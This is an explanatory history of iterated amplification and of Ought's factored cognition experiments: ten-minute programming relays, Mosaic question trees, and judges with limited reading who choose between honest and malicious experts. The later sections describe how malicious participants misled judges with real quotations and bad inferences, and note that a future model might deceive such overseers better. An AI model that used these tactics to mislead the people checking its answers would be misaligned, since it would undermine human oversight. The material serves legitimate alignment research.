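# Why iterated amplification and factored cognition experiments stalled

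## What iterated amplification claims and what an experiment could test

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or even check. Paul Christiano developed it in blog posts starting in 2016 and in a 2018 paper with two colleagues at OpenAI. The central idea is to split a hard question into easier ones and keep splitting until each piece is small enough for a person to handle. Between 2018 and 2020, the San Francisco non-profit Ought and a small team at OpenAI recruited people to test whether hard thinking can be done in such pieces, but the work stopped before it gave a clear answer.

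### Training on answers that nobody can check

A machine learning system learns from a signal that scores its outputs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label images. But no single person can take in enough evidence to score a design for a city's transit system, and waiting ten years to see how the network performs is too slow for training. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, but a system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

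Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, gave a more everyday example in a June 2019 talk. Someone asks whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser says the possible complications outweigh the benefits, and another says the operation pays for itself within ten years. Both answers sound sensible, and the asker cannot tell which is better. If the asker's score alone determines the advisers' reward, as it would for a model in training, the reward goes to whichever answer sounds more convincing.

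Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the problem as a trade-off. A model that imitates human experts is safer because it stays within the range of known human behaviour, but this also limits it to roughly human ability. Training on long-run outcomes lets a model find strategies that no person would have thought of, some of which score well without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano was looking for a way to avoid this trade-off. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a fair account of his views, gives the goal as arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with less carefully built systems and only try to help their operators.

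### Amplify, distil, repeat

The procedure starts with a person, H, and a model, X, whose first answers are random. H receives a question, writes a subquestion, reads X's answer to it, writes another, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer. *Amplification* means this arrangement, in which a person becomes more capable by handing subquestions to copies of a helper model. In the first round the helpers are useless, so H ignores them and answers whatever a person can answer alone. X then trains to produce H's final answers directly, without the subquestions in between. That step is *distillation*: one fast model learns to reproduce what a slower system does. In the next round H has helpers that can deal with simple questions and can therefore answer slightly harder ones, and X trains on those answers in turn. In symbols:

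X[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, X[n]))

Training takes many more questions than a person could work through. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, which learns from records of H's decisions how H splits questions and combines the answers. This model stands in for H and, together with X, generates the training data.

Cotra's summary compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, where a slow search through possible moves improves on a network's first guesses and the network then learns to predict the search's results. The rules of Go determine who won, but nothing outside the loop scores the answers in iterated amplification. H's standard for a good transit plan is implicit in how H weighs the subanswers about cost and usefulness, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill.

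If the rounds went on forever and every copy were perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. This definition describes an unlimited tree of people, each with more people below to ask. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who worked on related experiments at OpenAI, gave the example of planning a holiday, in which one copy of you looks up flights, another looks up climates, a third checks the travel rules, and you combine what they report. No one can build HCH, and even in theory the questions have to get smaller on the way down, because a question that everyone forwards unchanged never gets answered.

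Suppose a city must choose between two transit designs (a simplified version of an example from Christiano and colleagues), and each person may ask exactly two subquestions. The person at the top asks which design is more useful and which is cheaper. The person who gets the usefulness question asks which design serves more riders and which runs more reliably, and the person who gets the cost question asks about construction and upkeep. Four people at the bottom answer from the documents in front of them, for a total of seven people on three levels. A tree with n levels needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 people.

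| Levels | People in the tree | Total work at ten minutes each | Training rounds needed to imitate the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 170 hours | 10 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ years | 100 |

The last column shows why distillation is needed. The first model imitates one person. The second imitates a person with two such helpers, in effect a team of three, and the third imitates a team of seven. In every round a person works with only two model helpers, however large a team those helpers represent, so a hundred rounds of perfect copying would reproduce the answers of a team too large to exist. In practice copying is imperfect. In the paper's tests, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was imitating, and its errors carried over into the next level.

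### Three claims that can fail separately

It is possible to accept some of iterated amplification's claims and doubt others. The decomposition claim is that splitting a hard question into parts and combining the answers gives a better result than one person or one model could reach alone. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption, but they require only that teamwork help a little, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the model being trained still has something to learn from. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model would have no office politics and no need to work at the same time.

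However, the modest claim has to hold again at every round, and together the rounds amount to a much bolder claim. In Cotra's formulation, there must be some people who, given unlimited time and memory and assistants about as clever as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Someone might accept the 10 per cent claim and still doubt this one.

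The imitation claim is that a single network can learn to give the tree's answers with a manageable amount of computation. The 2018 paper tested it on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points. The model being trained, X, learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with splitting, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say these tests shed no light on whether people can decompose real tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the text of a presentation by Stuhlmüller, said that distillation in richer domains would need far better machine learning than existed in May 2018. Redwood Research's more recent *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* says that training a weaker model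 on a stronger one's outputs takes few resources and brings it mostly or fully up to the stronger one's performance. This makes the imitation claim easier to believe, although an enormous tree's abilities, unlike a stronger model's, might not fit inside one network.

Cotra lists two conditions for safety. A team of helpers that all serve H's interests must not become a system that pursues something else, and distillation must not introduce new aims. According to Ought's presentation, the scheme is attractive because any bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller added that this is far from a guarantee.

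The experiments with people tested only the decomposition claim. Evans (2020) writes in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that they involved no machine learning, so they could not test distillation. Cotra's summary does credit Ought with gathering evidence on whether amplification keeps a system aligned, and some of Ought's later participants played malicious experts who were instructed to mislead. Their attempts can show whether a judgement made in pieces is reliable, which is also a question about decomposition, but they provide little evidence about the aims a model acquires in training.

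### Factored cognition

Ought used the term *factored cognition* for solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each done by someone who sees only that piece. The hypothesis is that a group working this way can match what one person achieves over a long time, for essentially all important tasks. Ought also hoped that a large enough tree of these pieces could outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. The 2018 presentation gives fifteen minutes as an example of the time each person might have, and Ought's programming experiments later that year set the limit at ten.

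The time limit enforces isolation. Each participant works in a workspace that holds one question, some notes and the answers to any subquestions, and nothing else passes between participants. A subquestion must therefore be self-contained, so that someone who knows nothing of the larger problem can answer it. That person cannot answer "Why did the protagonist crash the car?" unless it comes with a pointer, a reference that lets them open the book and read parts of it. These restrictions matter for the later training because a model can learn only from what is recorded, which would not include anything a participant had worked out over an afternoon and kept in mind.

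The hypothesis is certainly true in one narrow sense, because workspaces of this kind can carry out any computation. Ought (2018) reported a demonstration by its engineer Derek Elkins, who used question-answering to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Once a person had worked through two small expressions, the software could evaluate all later ones by reusing the recorded steps. So when a group fails at a task that some program could do, it fails because people working in short turns did not come up with the program. In his presentation, Stuhlmüller gave exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook as a hard case. A reader who has got that far has solved many easier exercises and acquired concepts and hunches along the way. A participant with fifteen minutes has none of this background, and Stuhlmüller admitted that it was not entirely clear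 to him how to replace it.

Ought tested the hypothesis in two forms. In *factored generation*, participants produce an answer by decomposition. In *factored evaluation*, they decompose the work of judging answers that someone else supplies. Ought's October 2019 update illustrates the difference with the simple task of listing the nouns in a sentence. A participant in a generation experiment returns a list, while a participant in an evaluation experiment says which of two proposed answers is better. In the eye surgery example, the patient cannot compare the two recommendations directly, but can compare two summaries of what the ten most relevant Reddit posts say about the decision by reading the posts. A chain of such comparisons might eventually settle which recommendation is better.

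Ought switched from generating answers to evaluating them in March 2019. Generation had required extremely large trees for any question of interest. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, as in Sudoku, and where experts or models can already give good answers, there is little reason to rebuild those answers from tiny steps. Evaluation also suits machine learning better, since a judgment about which of two answers is better can be used directly as a reward, whereas a demonstration doesn't specify how to score an attempt that differs from it. The switch brought Ought's work close to *debate*, a sister proposal in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. It also changed what a success would mean, because people who can check an answer in pieces may still be unable to produce one that way.

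### Why people stood in for models

The plan was always for models to eventually take over the participants' work. Ought wrote in its October 2019 update that machine learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning", so people did all the work at that time.

Christiano, who sat on Ought's board and gave it money, had a further reason to want this done early. In the summer of 2019 he publicly argued that Ought was "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment". A model trained on a measurable objective behaves, in the best case, like an expert who works for whatever the client rewards. Experiments with paid experts could therefore show which rewards draw out what the experts know. Christiano wanted these experiments working well at scale before models became strong enough to take part, and he expected to learn enough from them to revise the scheme substantially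 or perhaps reject it.

Using people kept the trees small. Barnes told Filan that a 30-node tree needs 30 different people, since nobody may carry context from one part of the tree to another. If a few dozen strangers solve a hard textbook exercise in short turns, decomposition works for at least that exercise. Their failure would be only weak evidence against the claim about a tree of 10³⁰ people, because a bigger group or a better way of splitting the question might have succeeded.

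### What "stalled" means here

As of its July 2018 update, Ought had not yet done any serious experiments. That December, it called its first multi-person trials exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence in either direction. By June 2019, Stuhlmüller was more hopeful and expected "relatively conclusive evidence" over the next year or so on whether factored evaluation can work for limited sets of questions.

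Ought (2020), published in January, was the last report on a new experiment with human participants. Participants who each saw only one step of an argument could identify some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed so widely that Ought called the method brittle. Ought recommended that later work show that trees five levels deep are reliable on more claims than trees two levels deep, move from single film reviews to whole collections of books, and fix the analysis of the next experiment in advance. No report of these follow-ups appeared. A July 2020 post covered programming experiments that dated back to 2018.

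Around 2023 Wei Dai, a long-standing commentator on Christiano's proposals, asked under Evans's announcement of the January report whether this was the final update. Wei Dai thought the results did not look very conclusive and the promised experiments seemed never to have come, and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. By September 2025 nobody had replied there. The experiments had stalled in the sense that they stopped while their question was still open, without a published finding that the idea had failed.

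There are four candidate explanations for the stall. Perhaps hard thinking does not divide into self-contained pieces, and no better design would have fixed the participants' difficulties. Perhaps experiments with people alone take too much time and labour for what they can show. The language models of the day may have been too weak to take over the participants' work, so the trees could not grow. Or the organisations may have changed their priorities and moved their researchers to other projects.

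## Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteer programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. Ben Goldhaber wrote the software and ran the games. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reported that the volunteers solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

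### How the relay worked

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, suggested the game. In his version, each player would have ten minutes to write the email to the next player. He wanted to know how much splitting work into ten-minute turns slows it down, and how the slowdown depends on the length of the turns. The work seemed impossible to him with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns.

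Ought replaced the email with a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player received only the problem. The software enforced only the time limit, because Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if nobody told them how to divide the work. A relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the puzzle website Project Euler can check automatically.

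Project Euler's problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of them, *Counting Summations* (2004), is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. (For five there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.) Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, and they expected the relay to take substantially longer. On a complex problem, a player might spend all ten minutes reading and understanding the task, so most players would have to work on a smaller piece that someone earlier in the chain had prepared.

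### Four problems solved out of forty

In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four: Counting Summations, Palindromic Sums, Reversible Numbers and Prize Strings. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought's December 2018 update also reports four solved problems but has slightly different counts otherwise, with 98 sign-ups, 281 turns, about 47 hours and 25 problems that had *at least* five turns.

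The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but each problem got an average of just seven turns, or 70 minutes. Many of these problems would have taken one person at least that long. If working in relay only doubled the time needed, a problem that takes one person 45 minutes would take 90, and would still be unsolved after 70. Many of the 36 failures may therefore have happened only because people stopped playing.

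Goldhaber and Evans published the time spent in relay on ten of the problems, along with an estimate of the time one person would need for each. The figures for the four solved problems and the worst of the unsolved ones are below.

| Outcome | Turns | Relay time (minutes) | Estimated solo time (minutes) | Relay ÷ solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (Prize Strings) | 3 | 30 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Solved | 4 | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
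| Solved | 7 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Solved | 10 | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Unsolved (Step Numbers) | 41 | 410 | 80 | more than 5.1 |

The four solved problems took 240 minutes in total by relay, against an estimated 141 for one person working alone, a slowdown of 1.7. This figure leaves out every relay that went badly; otherwise it would be a remarkably good result for strangers with ten minutes each. For example, if each problem would take one person half an hour, the relay's true slowdown varied between 1 and 20, and players lost interest after ten turns, only relays with a slowdown of about 3 or less would finish. Their average slowdown would look low even if the typical slowdown were 10. For an unsolved problem, we can calculate only a minimum slowdown, since nobody knows how many more turns the Step Numbers relay would have needed after its forty-first.

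Dividing the volunteers' total time by the estimated solo time for the four problems they solved gives a slowdown of about 20. This figure is too high, because it counts every relay that people abandoned early as wasted work. The true slowdown from working in relay is probably between 1.7 and 20, and these data are not enough to narrow that range much further.

The four problems the relay solved were also the easier ones. According to Project Euler, between about 8,800 and 35,000 members have solved each of them, compared with about 4,500 for Step Numbers and 2,300 for A Scoop of Blancmange, two problems the relay failed to solve. These totals are only a rough guide to difficulty, partly because many members start with the oldest problems.

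The solo times are uncertain too. In Prize Strings, a school records each child as on time, late or absent on each of 30 days, and the solver has to count the possible records with no three absences in a row and no more than one late arrival. The estimated time for one person was 27 minutes, but Somers (2011), in *Project Euler problem 191*, describes needing seven to ten hours. He first tried to count the records that lose the prize and subtract them, which led to pages of special cases. Eventually he realised he could build the records one day at a time and keep a running count of six types. He thought someone with a lot of practice could probably solve it in under an hour. The three relay players who took 30 minutes were 14 to 20 times faster than Somers was alone.

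### Long notes and a one-line bug

One player commented under Goldhaber and Evans's post that the game felt like returning to one's own project after a break and being unable to tell from the notes what to do next. On some problems this player could follow the earlier work and add to it. Others had a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to rephrase them for the next person.

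Notes like these make each turn less useful than the one before. The first player reads one paragraph and has almost ten minutes to think, while the twentieth may have no time left after reading. A player can spend a turn tidying up the notes, as several did on a problem about prime triples, but that turn produces no new mathematics.

The longest relay, with 41 players, failed for a different reason. In Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, the task was to count the step numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits. A step number is one in which each digit differs from the next by one, as in 45656. There are too many to check individually. *Problem 178*, by the programmer Stephan Brumme, builds them from left to right and tracks only the current digit, how many digits are still to come, and which digits have already appeared. His program records which digits have appeared in a bitmask, a row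 of ten on/off switches, one for each digit. This leaves at most 1,024 × 10 × 40 = 409,600 cases, and the program finishes in less than a hundredth of a second.

The relay players also used a bitmask and made substantial progress, but one line of their code set the switch for the first digit to "off". For example, 9876543210 contains all ten digits, but its only 9 is at the front, so the program treats the 9 as missing and leaves the number out. The program still runs, but the total it prints is too low. Project Euler's check shows that the answer is wrong but not where the mistake is. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure. The problem and the code were too large for players to find the faulty line in ten minutes.

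Someone who had written the whole program could have spent an hour checking it line by line. A relay player first had to work out what each line was for, and anything they learned was lost at the end of the turn unless they put it in the notes. Adding players doesn't solve this, because each one has to start the search again.

Other relays came close. After 13 attempts on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001, so the problem still counted as unsolved. Seven people made significant progress on another problem, Empty Chairs, but didn't finish it.

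The player who complained about the ten-page notes made the most progress when there was a clear next step. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Factored cognition requires self-contained pieces like this, and in this case the approach worked. But the player said such pieces were not always available, because finding a bug often means understanding both the problem and the code.

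Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help. Players could spend part of a turn preparing the next one, for instance by restating the problem in simpler terms. They could write tests to check solutions to subproblems. They could also keep a list of tasks, marking which were ready to do and which still needed to be more concrete. The players themselves started to label their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs so that newcomers could see what to skip. Goldhaber later added that it helps to decide in advance exactly what each piece of work should produce, because the person doing it then needs to know much less about the rest. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

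### What the failures are evidence of

The first difficulty Ought lists is inexperience. A relay goes well when players make small contributions and leave the problem in a better state for the next person, and people needed several attempts to get a feel for this. The average volunteer had fewer than three turns, so most stopped at about the point where they might have started to improve.

Skill also varied widely, and some volunteers could not have solved the programming problems even with unlimited time. When a chain that includes such people fails, the cause may have nothing to do with the ten-minute limit. Most players were also strangers with little reason to trust each other's code. Ought started running relays with small fixed teams to address these difficulties, but by the 2020 write-up it had decided to pause Relay. Measuring the slowdown would require giving the same problems to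 comparable people working alone under controlled conditions, which nobody did.

A relay is also a chain, whereas HCH is a tree in which each person sees only one subquestion. All the work in the relay passed through a single document that every player had to read, so the notes grew with the length of the chain. The relay was easier in one respect, because every player could see the whole problem and nobody had to make subquestions self-contained. Goldhaber and Evans accept that their experiment is less relevant if the tree structure matters. The ten-page notes are probably a weakness specific to chains. The one-line bug is more worrying, because even in a tree someone would have had to think of asking whether the program recorded the first digit correctly.

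The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion, that the participants had completely failed to factor the problems. He argued against the whole idea of dividing up problems in this way in a 2022 post that he called an uncharitable rant, where he retold the experiment as he had heard it from a participant. In this account, people spent their turns catching up on a mostly useless document and kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one in most cases, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth wrote that turns lasted five minutes, though he said he was not sure, and the limit was actually ten.

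If his source was right about the lone solvers, even the successes are not evidence for decomposition. The account is plausible, given how much the volunteers differed in skill, but it does not fit every case. Goldhaber and Evans describe three players on Prize Strings quickly building on each other's work until they had the answer, and the player who wrote the prime test did useful work on an isolated piece.

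Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with *inexperienced* players is *probably* less efficient on Project Euler problems. They say "probably" because they made no rigorous comparison, and they note that players might improve after working out strategies for dividing and coordinating the work. Goldhaber wrote in the comments that the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question. The groups had found the problems hard, and he could not tell whether the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software was to blame.

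The experiment shows only that untrained strangers struggle to pass on a half-finished program every ten minutes. It cannot show whether practised teams would struggle too, and finding out would have taken much more of programmers' time. Giving all forty problems the 41 turns that Step Numbers received would have taken about 270 hours, nearly six times what Ought got.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who took factored cognition seriously, had predicted poor results before anyone played the game. His forecast was about Shlegeris's example problem, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris had been 75 per cent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, because explaining a half-understood problem is so difficult. That would mean over 250 hours of work,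 or 1,500 players. His intuition was that the relay would never succeed unless one of the players was an expert who could solve the problem within a single turn, though he added that he was not properly imagining the clever strategies players might develop over time.

Shah thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, but he found it plausible that even then the fifth player would read the problem, see the answer and ignore the first four players' notes. This is close to what Wentworth's source described. Shah reposted the forecast in reply to Wentworth and remained more hopeful than Wentworth about dividing up problems among AI systems. Someone who already expected ten-minute relays to fail has little reason to give up on the larger idea because they did. Shah added that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, and that the players could perhaps have done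 much better with a protocol agreed in advance. His figure of 1,500 players remains untested, since Ought's volunteers took 281 turns on all forty problems combined.

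## Answering and checking questions in trees

In the relay, all the work passed down a single line of players. Ought also experimented with the tree structure that iterated amplification requires. It used Mosaic, a web app in which people answer a question by writing subquestions for others. In July 2018, Ought expected a test with about five people to be an easy way to get evidence on how much harder decomposition becomes when participants are truly isolated from each other. By October 2019, more than 60 people were taking part, but Ought still had not shown that the method worked.

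### Ninety seconds per workspace

Mosaic gives every question its own workspace. A participant reads the question and either answers it or writes subquestions, which become workspaces for other people. Ought had planned for a manager to hand out the workspaces, but the job was too difficult, so its developer Zak Miller wrote a scheduler. It spread participants evenly over the main questions and put subquestions ahead of the questions that depended on them. Each workspace had a time budget, and participants could pass part of it to their subquestions.

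In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with this software, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Six sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In every session but the last, participants had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. Together, participants spent about 50 hours on the sessions, including discussions of strategy.

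A person working alone needs five to ten minutes for one of these questions. Ought found that a group working in Mosaic needed at least one to two hours, which is about 12 times as long in elapsed time (6 to 24 times, depending on which ends of the two ranges we compare). The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, mostly because the hour ran out.

Labour increased more than elapsed time, because in Mosaic several people work in parallel. In a relay only one player works at a time, so the two increase equally. If seven people spend an hour on a question that one person could answer in five minutes, they use 84 times as much labour. In one session the participants worked on five questions. If seven people divided an hour evenly among five such questions, they would spend 1.4 person-hours on each, which is still about 17 times as much as one person would need.

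Iterated amplification can tolerate inefficient teams, but their overhead limits what an experiment with people can test. A question that takes an expert a day would take a Mosaic group at least twelve days at the same rate, with several people working throughout.

Ought tried two remedies. The first was to limit characters instead of time, because the 90-second limit made participants frantic and may have made the questions harder than necessary. With a limit such as 400 characters of input and 400 of output, participants can think for as long as they like but still can't read the whole passage. This doesn't reduce the labour required.

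To save labour, Ought added *oracles*, participants with full background information and no limits, who answer some of the subquestions directly. For example, if a group could clearly work out who is narrating a passage, an oracle can identify the narrator and leave the harder question of the narrator's attitude to the others. This makes the trees smaller, but a correct answer at the top no longer proves that people could have produced it entirely in small pieces. That conclusion also depends on the experimenters being right that the skipped branches would have been easy.

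Participants also needed shared habits. For example, they had no settled rule on whether to use a branch's whole time budget or return any time they could not use well. Ought wrote in December 2018 that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but thought these questions had probably not tested the hardest part of the problem. An SAT question has a short text and a fixed set of possible answers, whereas much of the difficulty in open-ended work is deciding what to look for.

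### From giving answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, partly because it expected checking answers to be easier than producing them in many cases. It also wanted to use existing experts' answers unchanged if people could check them, including answers from models trained end to end (only on whether their final output is good).

The third reason was that generation needed large trees. Oracles could summarise whole branches, but someone would have to choose which branches to leave to the other participants. Ought considered giving this choice to adversaries, who would win if they found a case where decomposition failed. Participants would then spend their time on disputed points, which is close to factored evaluation.

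The last reason concerned training. Suppose a participant lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog" and "park", while one model answers "dog" and another answers "dog, park, quickly". The participant's list doesn't show which mistake is worse, but a judge can decide by comparing the two answers. Stuhlmüller described the switch as changing the distillation step from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He thought imitation was easier to explain but that reinforcement learning would probably be necessary to compete with other ways of building AI.

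Ought had built Mosaic for generation experiments, and it was poorly suited to the new ones. By October 2019 the engineers were working on a replacement, Mosaic2, that could run generation, evaluation and debate experiments without a separate app for each.

### A judge who cannot read the review

The new experiments created an artificial gap in knowledge. Two participants, the *experts*, read an entire album review from the music magazine Pitchfork. A third participant, the *judge*, had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, roughly 110 words. Each expert proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer.

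Suppose the reviewer admires a band's ambition but finds the album too long. The honest expert reports this, while the malicious expert says the reviewer considers the length the album's great strength. The judge can't tell who is right, so asks whether the reviewer criticises the length. Both experts answer, and a new judge, who sees only this question and the two answers to it, chooses between them.

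The malicious expert now quotes the reviewer calling the album "generous". The quotation is real, because the rules forbid lying about what the text says or where in the text a quotation comes from. The second judge asks what the next sentence says. A third judge sees the experts' answers and can choose between them without asking anything more, since the text shows which answer is right. In that sentence, the reviewer complains about the last half hour. The second judge therefore accepts the honest expert's answer about the length, and the first judge can use it to choose between the original answers. Each judge may ask up to six questions, and each question starts a new round with another judge.

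In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British Second World War plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One argument in its favour was that the television programme MythBusters had built a boat from the same material. After several subquestions, the judge saw a quotation showing that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier was possible.

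At that point it was easy to choose the better quotation. But someone also had to decide whether the presenters' doubts refuted the argument, and no quotation could settle that. The ban on false quotations protects the judges from invented facts, but they can still be misled by bad inferences from real ones.

The method works only if judges consistently choose the honest answer, even when the malicious expert is very strong. People may not think of the best ways to deceive a judge, but a future model might. To compensate, Ought gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest one, as Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter. An honest victory under these conditions is stronger evidence for the method, but a defeat is harder to interpret because the rules may have favoured the malicious expert too much.

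The incentives were uneven too. Malicious experts earned rewards for fooling the judge, but honest experts had no matching reward, and Ought relied on them to do their best. Stuhlmüller said that honest experts would need rewards in the long run. A model in training would have no other reason to be honest.

### Strategies, mistakes and a tree that never finished

Ought had hoped that people would discover good questions by playing, so it set the rules, told participants how they had done and waited for strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. Some useful habits appeared, but many of the strategies worked only under these rules and on Pitchfork reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to focus fully on the problem, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

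Participants, staff and advisers proposed several approaches. One was to split each answer into separate claims and have the experts give evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts were likely to mislead. Christiano and the Ought researcher William Saunders suggested always asking which procedure the judge should use to decide, and then following it. But the malicious expert can also propose a procedure, so the judge still has to recognise a good one. A fourth idea was to have the experts write out their complete arguments in a standard format at the start, so that others could check the steps. Ought considered none of the four sufficient on its own.

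Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) had run into a similar problem with Turkomatic, a system in which crowd workers both divide up tasks and carry them out. Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful, and quality improved substantially when the person who requested the work stepped in. Shah concluded from Ought's experience that training the human judges would be particularly important. An untrained group's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a trained group could do.

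Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or selected the wrong answer by accident. These mistakes matter more in a tree than in a single judgement. Suppose a tree has 43 judgements, each judge is right 95 per cent of the time, and the final answer depends on all of them. The chance that all 43 are right is 0.95⁴³, or about 11 per cent. If three people vote on each judgement and make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. With five people, it is about 95 per cent.

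Ought began to look into this kind of voting, which it called *ensembling*. In its next study, on film reviews, at least four people judged each step of a small fixed tree. Voting removes accidental mistakes, but it doesn't help when a clever malicious answer misleads most of the judges. It also requires three to five times as much judging.

Ought had hoped to avoid large trees by switching to evaluation, but it ended up with them again. In one example, which Ought called extreme, a tree ran for more than two months without an answer to the main question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments.

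A tree of 42 subquestions is small for a game with these rules. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the next six judges also asks six, the tree has 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. The actual tree may have had a different shape, and a judge can stop after fewer than six questions, but the maximum grows quickly with each level.

| Levels below the main question | Subquestions if every judge asks six | Subquestions in dispute on a single branch |
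|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 |
| 3 | 258 | 3 |
| 5 | 9,330 | 5 |

The last column shows the appeal of Ought's *Most Interesting Branch* rule. Under this rule, the two experts agree on one path down the tree to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. For example, if they disagree about an album's lyrics, production and length, they might pursue only the disagreement about length. The number of disputed questions then grows by one with each level instead of multiplying by six.

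The savings come from checking less, so a false answer can survive if it depends on a branch that the experts agreed not to explore. The honest expert also has to know which branch will expose the malicious expert's mistake, because no judge will look at the others. That is reasonable when the expert has read a short review and can see exactly where the other answer goes wrong, but less reasonable for an argument with hundreds of steps. The experiment also tests how well the experts pick a branch, and a good result wouldn't show whether judges could have handled the full tree. Shah compared this shortcut to debate, which also follows a single line of disagreement.

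Ought wrote of the results in October 2019, "We haven't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably". It did not report how often judges had chosen the honest answer, so its verdict can't be used to estimate how far the method was from working. Shah saw distinct progress but considered the experiments too exploratory for any big conclusions. Ought decided that its own staff would design the strategies from then on and test them on single-layer trees before moving to larger ones.

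### What the experiments cost

Ought could afford the wages for its experiments, though one explanation for the stall is that experiments with people cost too much for what they show. In October 2019, according to Ought, participants were working more than 150 hours a week, so they matched the total time of all seven 2018 sessions in under three days. Ought advertised the work at $25 an hour. At that rate, 150 hours a week cost $3,750, or about $195,000 a year, roughly a fifth of Ought's annual spending of about $1 million. After the film-review study, Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations, enough to pay these wages for more than nineteen years.

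Participants were not scarce either. After Christiano publicised the jobs in the summer of 2019, Ought temporarily took the advertisement down because, according to Stuhlmüller, it had received more applications than it could manage.

Time was a more serious constraint. Assignments varied in length, but if the 195 in the unfinished tree averaged 15 minutes, the tree took about 49 hours of work, a third of what the participants did in a week. Yet it ran for more than two months, at about three assignments a day. Participants worked remotely at hours they chose, and a judge who asked a question had to wait for other people to answer it. The evaluation experiments lasted from March to the end of 2019. Ought could run several trees at once, but if it needed the result of a two-month tree before each improvement to the rules, it had time for only about five improvements.

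Larger trees would have made the labour expensive as well. Suppose each question has six subquestions, and each subquestion needs an hour of work, split into four 15-minute assignments. A full tree with five levels of subquestions would then take 9,330 hours. Answering one question about one text would occupy all of Ought's participants for more than a year and cost about $233,000. Better strategies could reduce this greatly, since a good judge would not ask six questions every time. But Ought needed to finish trees to find out which strategies were better.

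Models could have helped most here. A capable model could answer 195 assignments in minutes, and thousands of copies could work at once. Ought was already testing whether GPT-2, an early language model, could split up questions, but it had to rely on people for the experiments themselves. Human trees took so much time and labor partly because the models were too weak to do the work.

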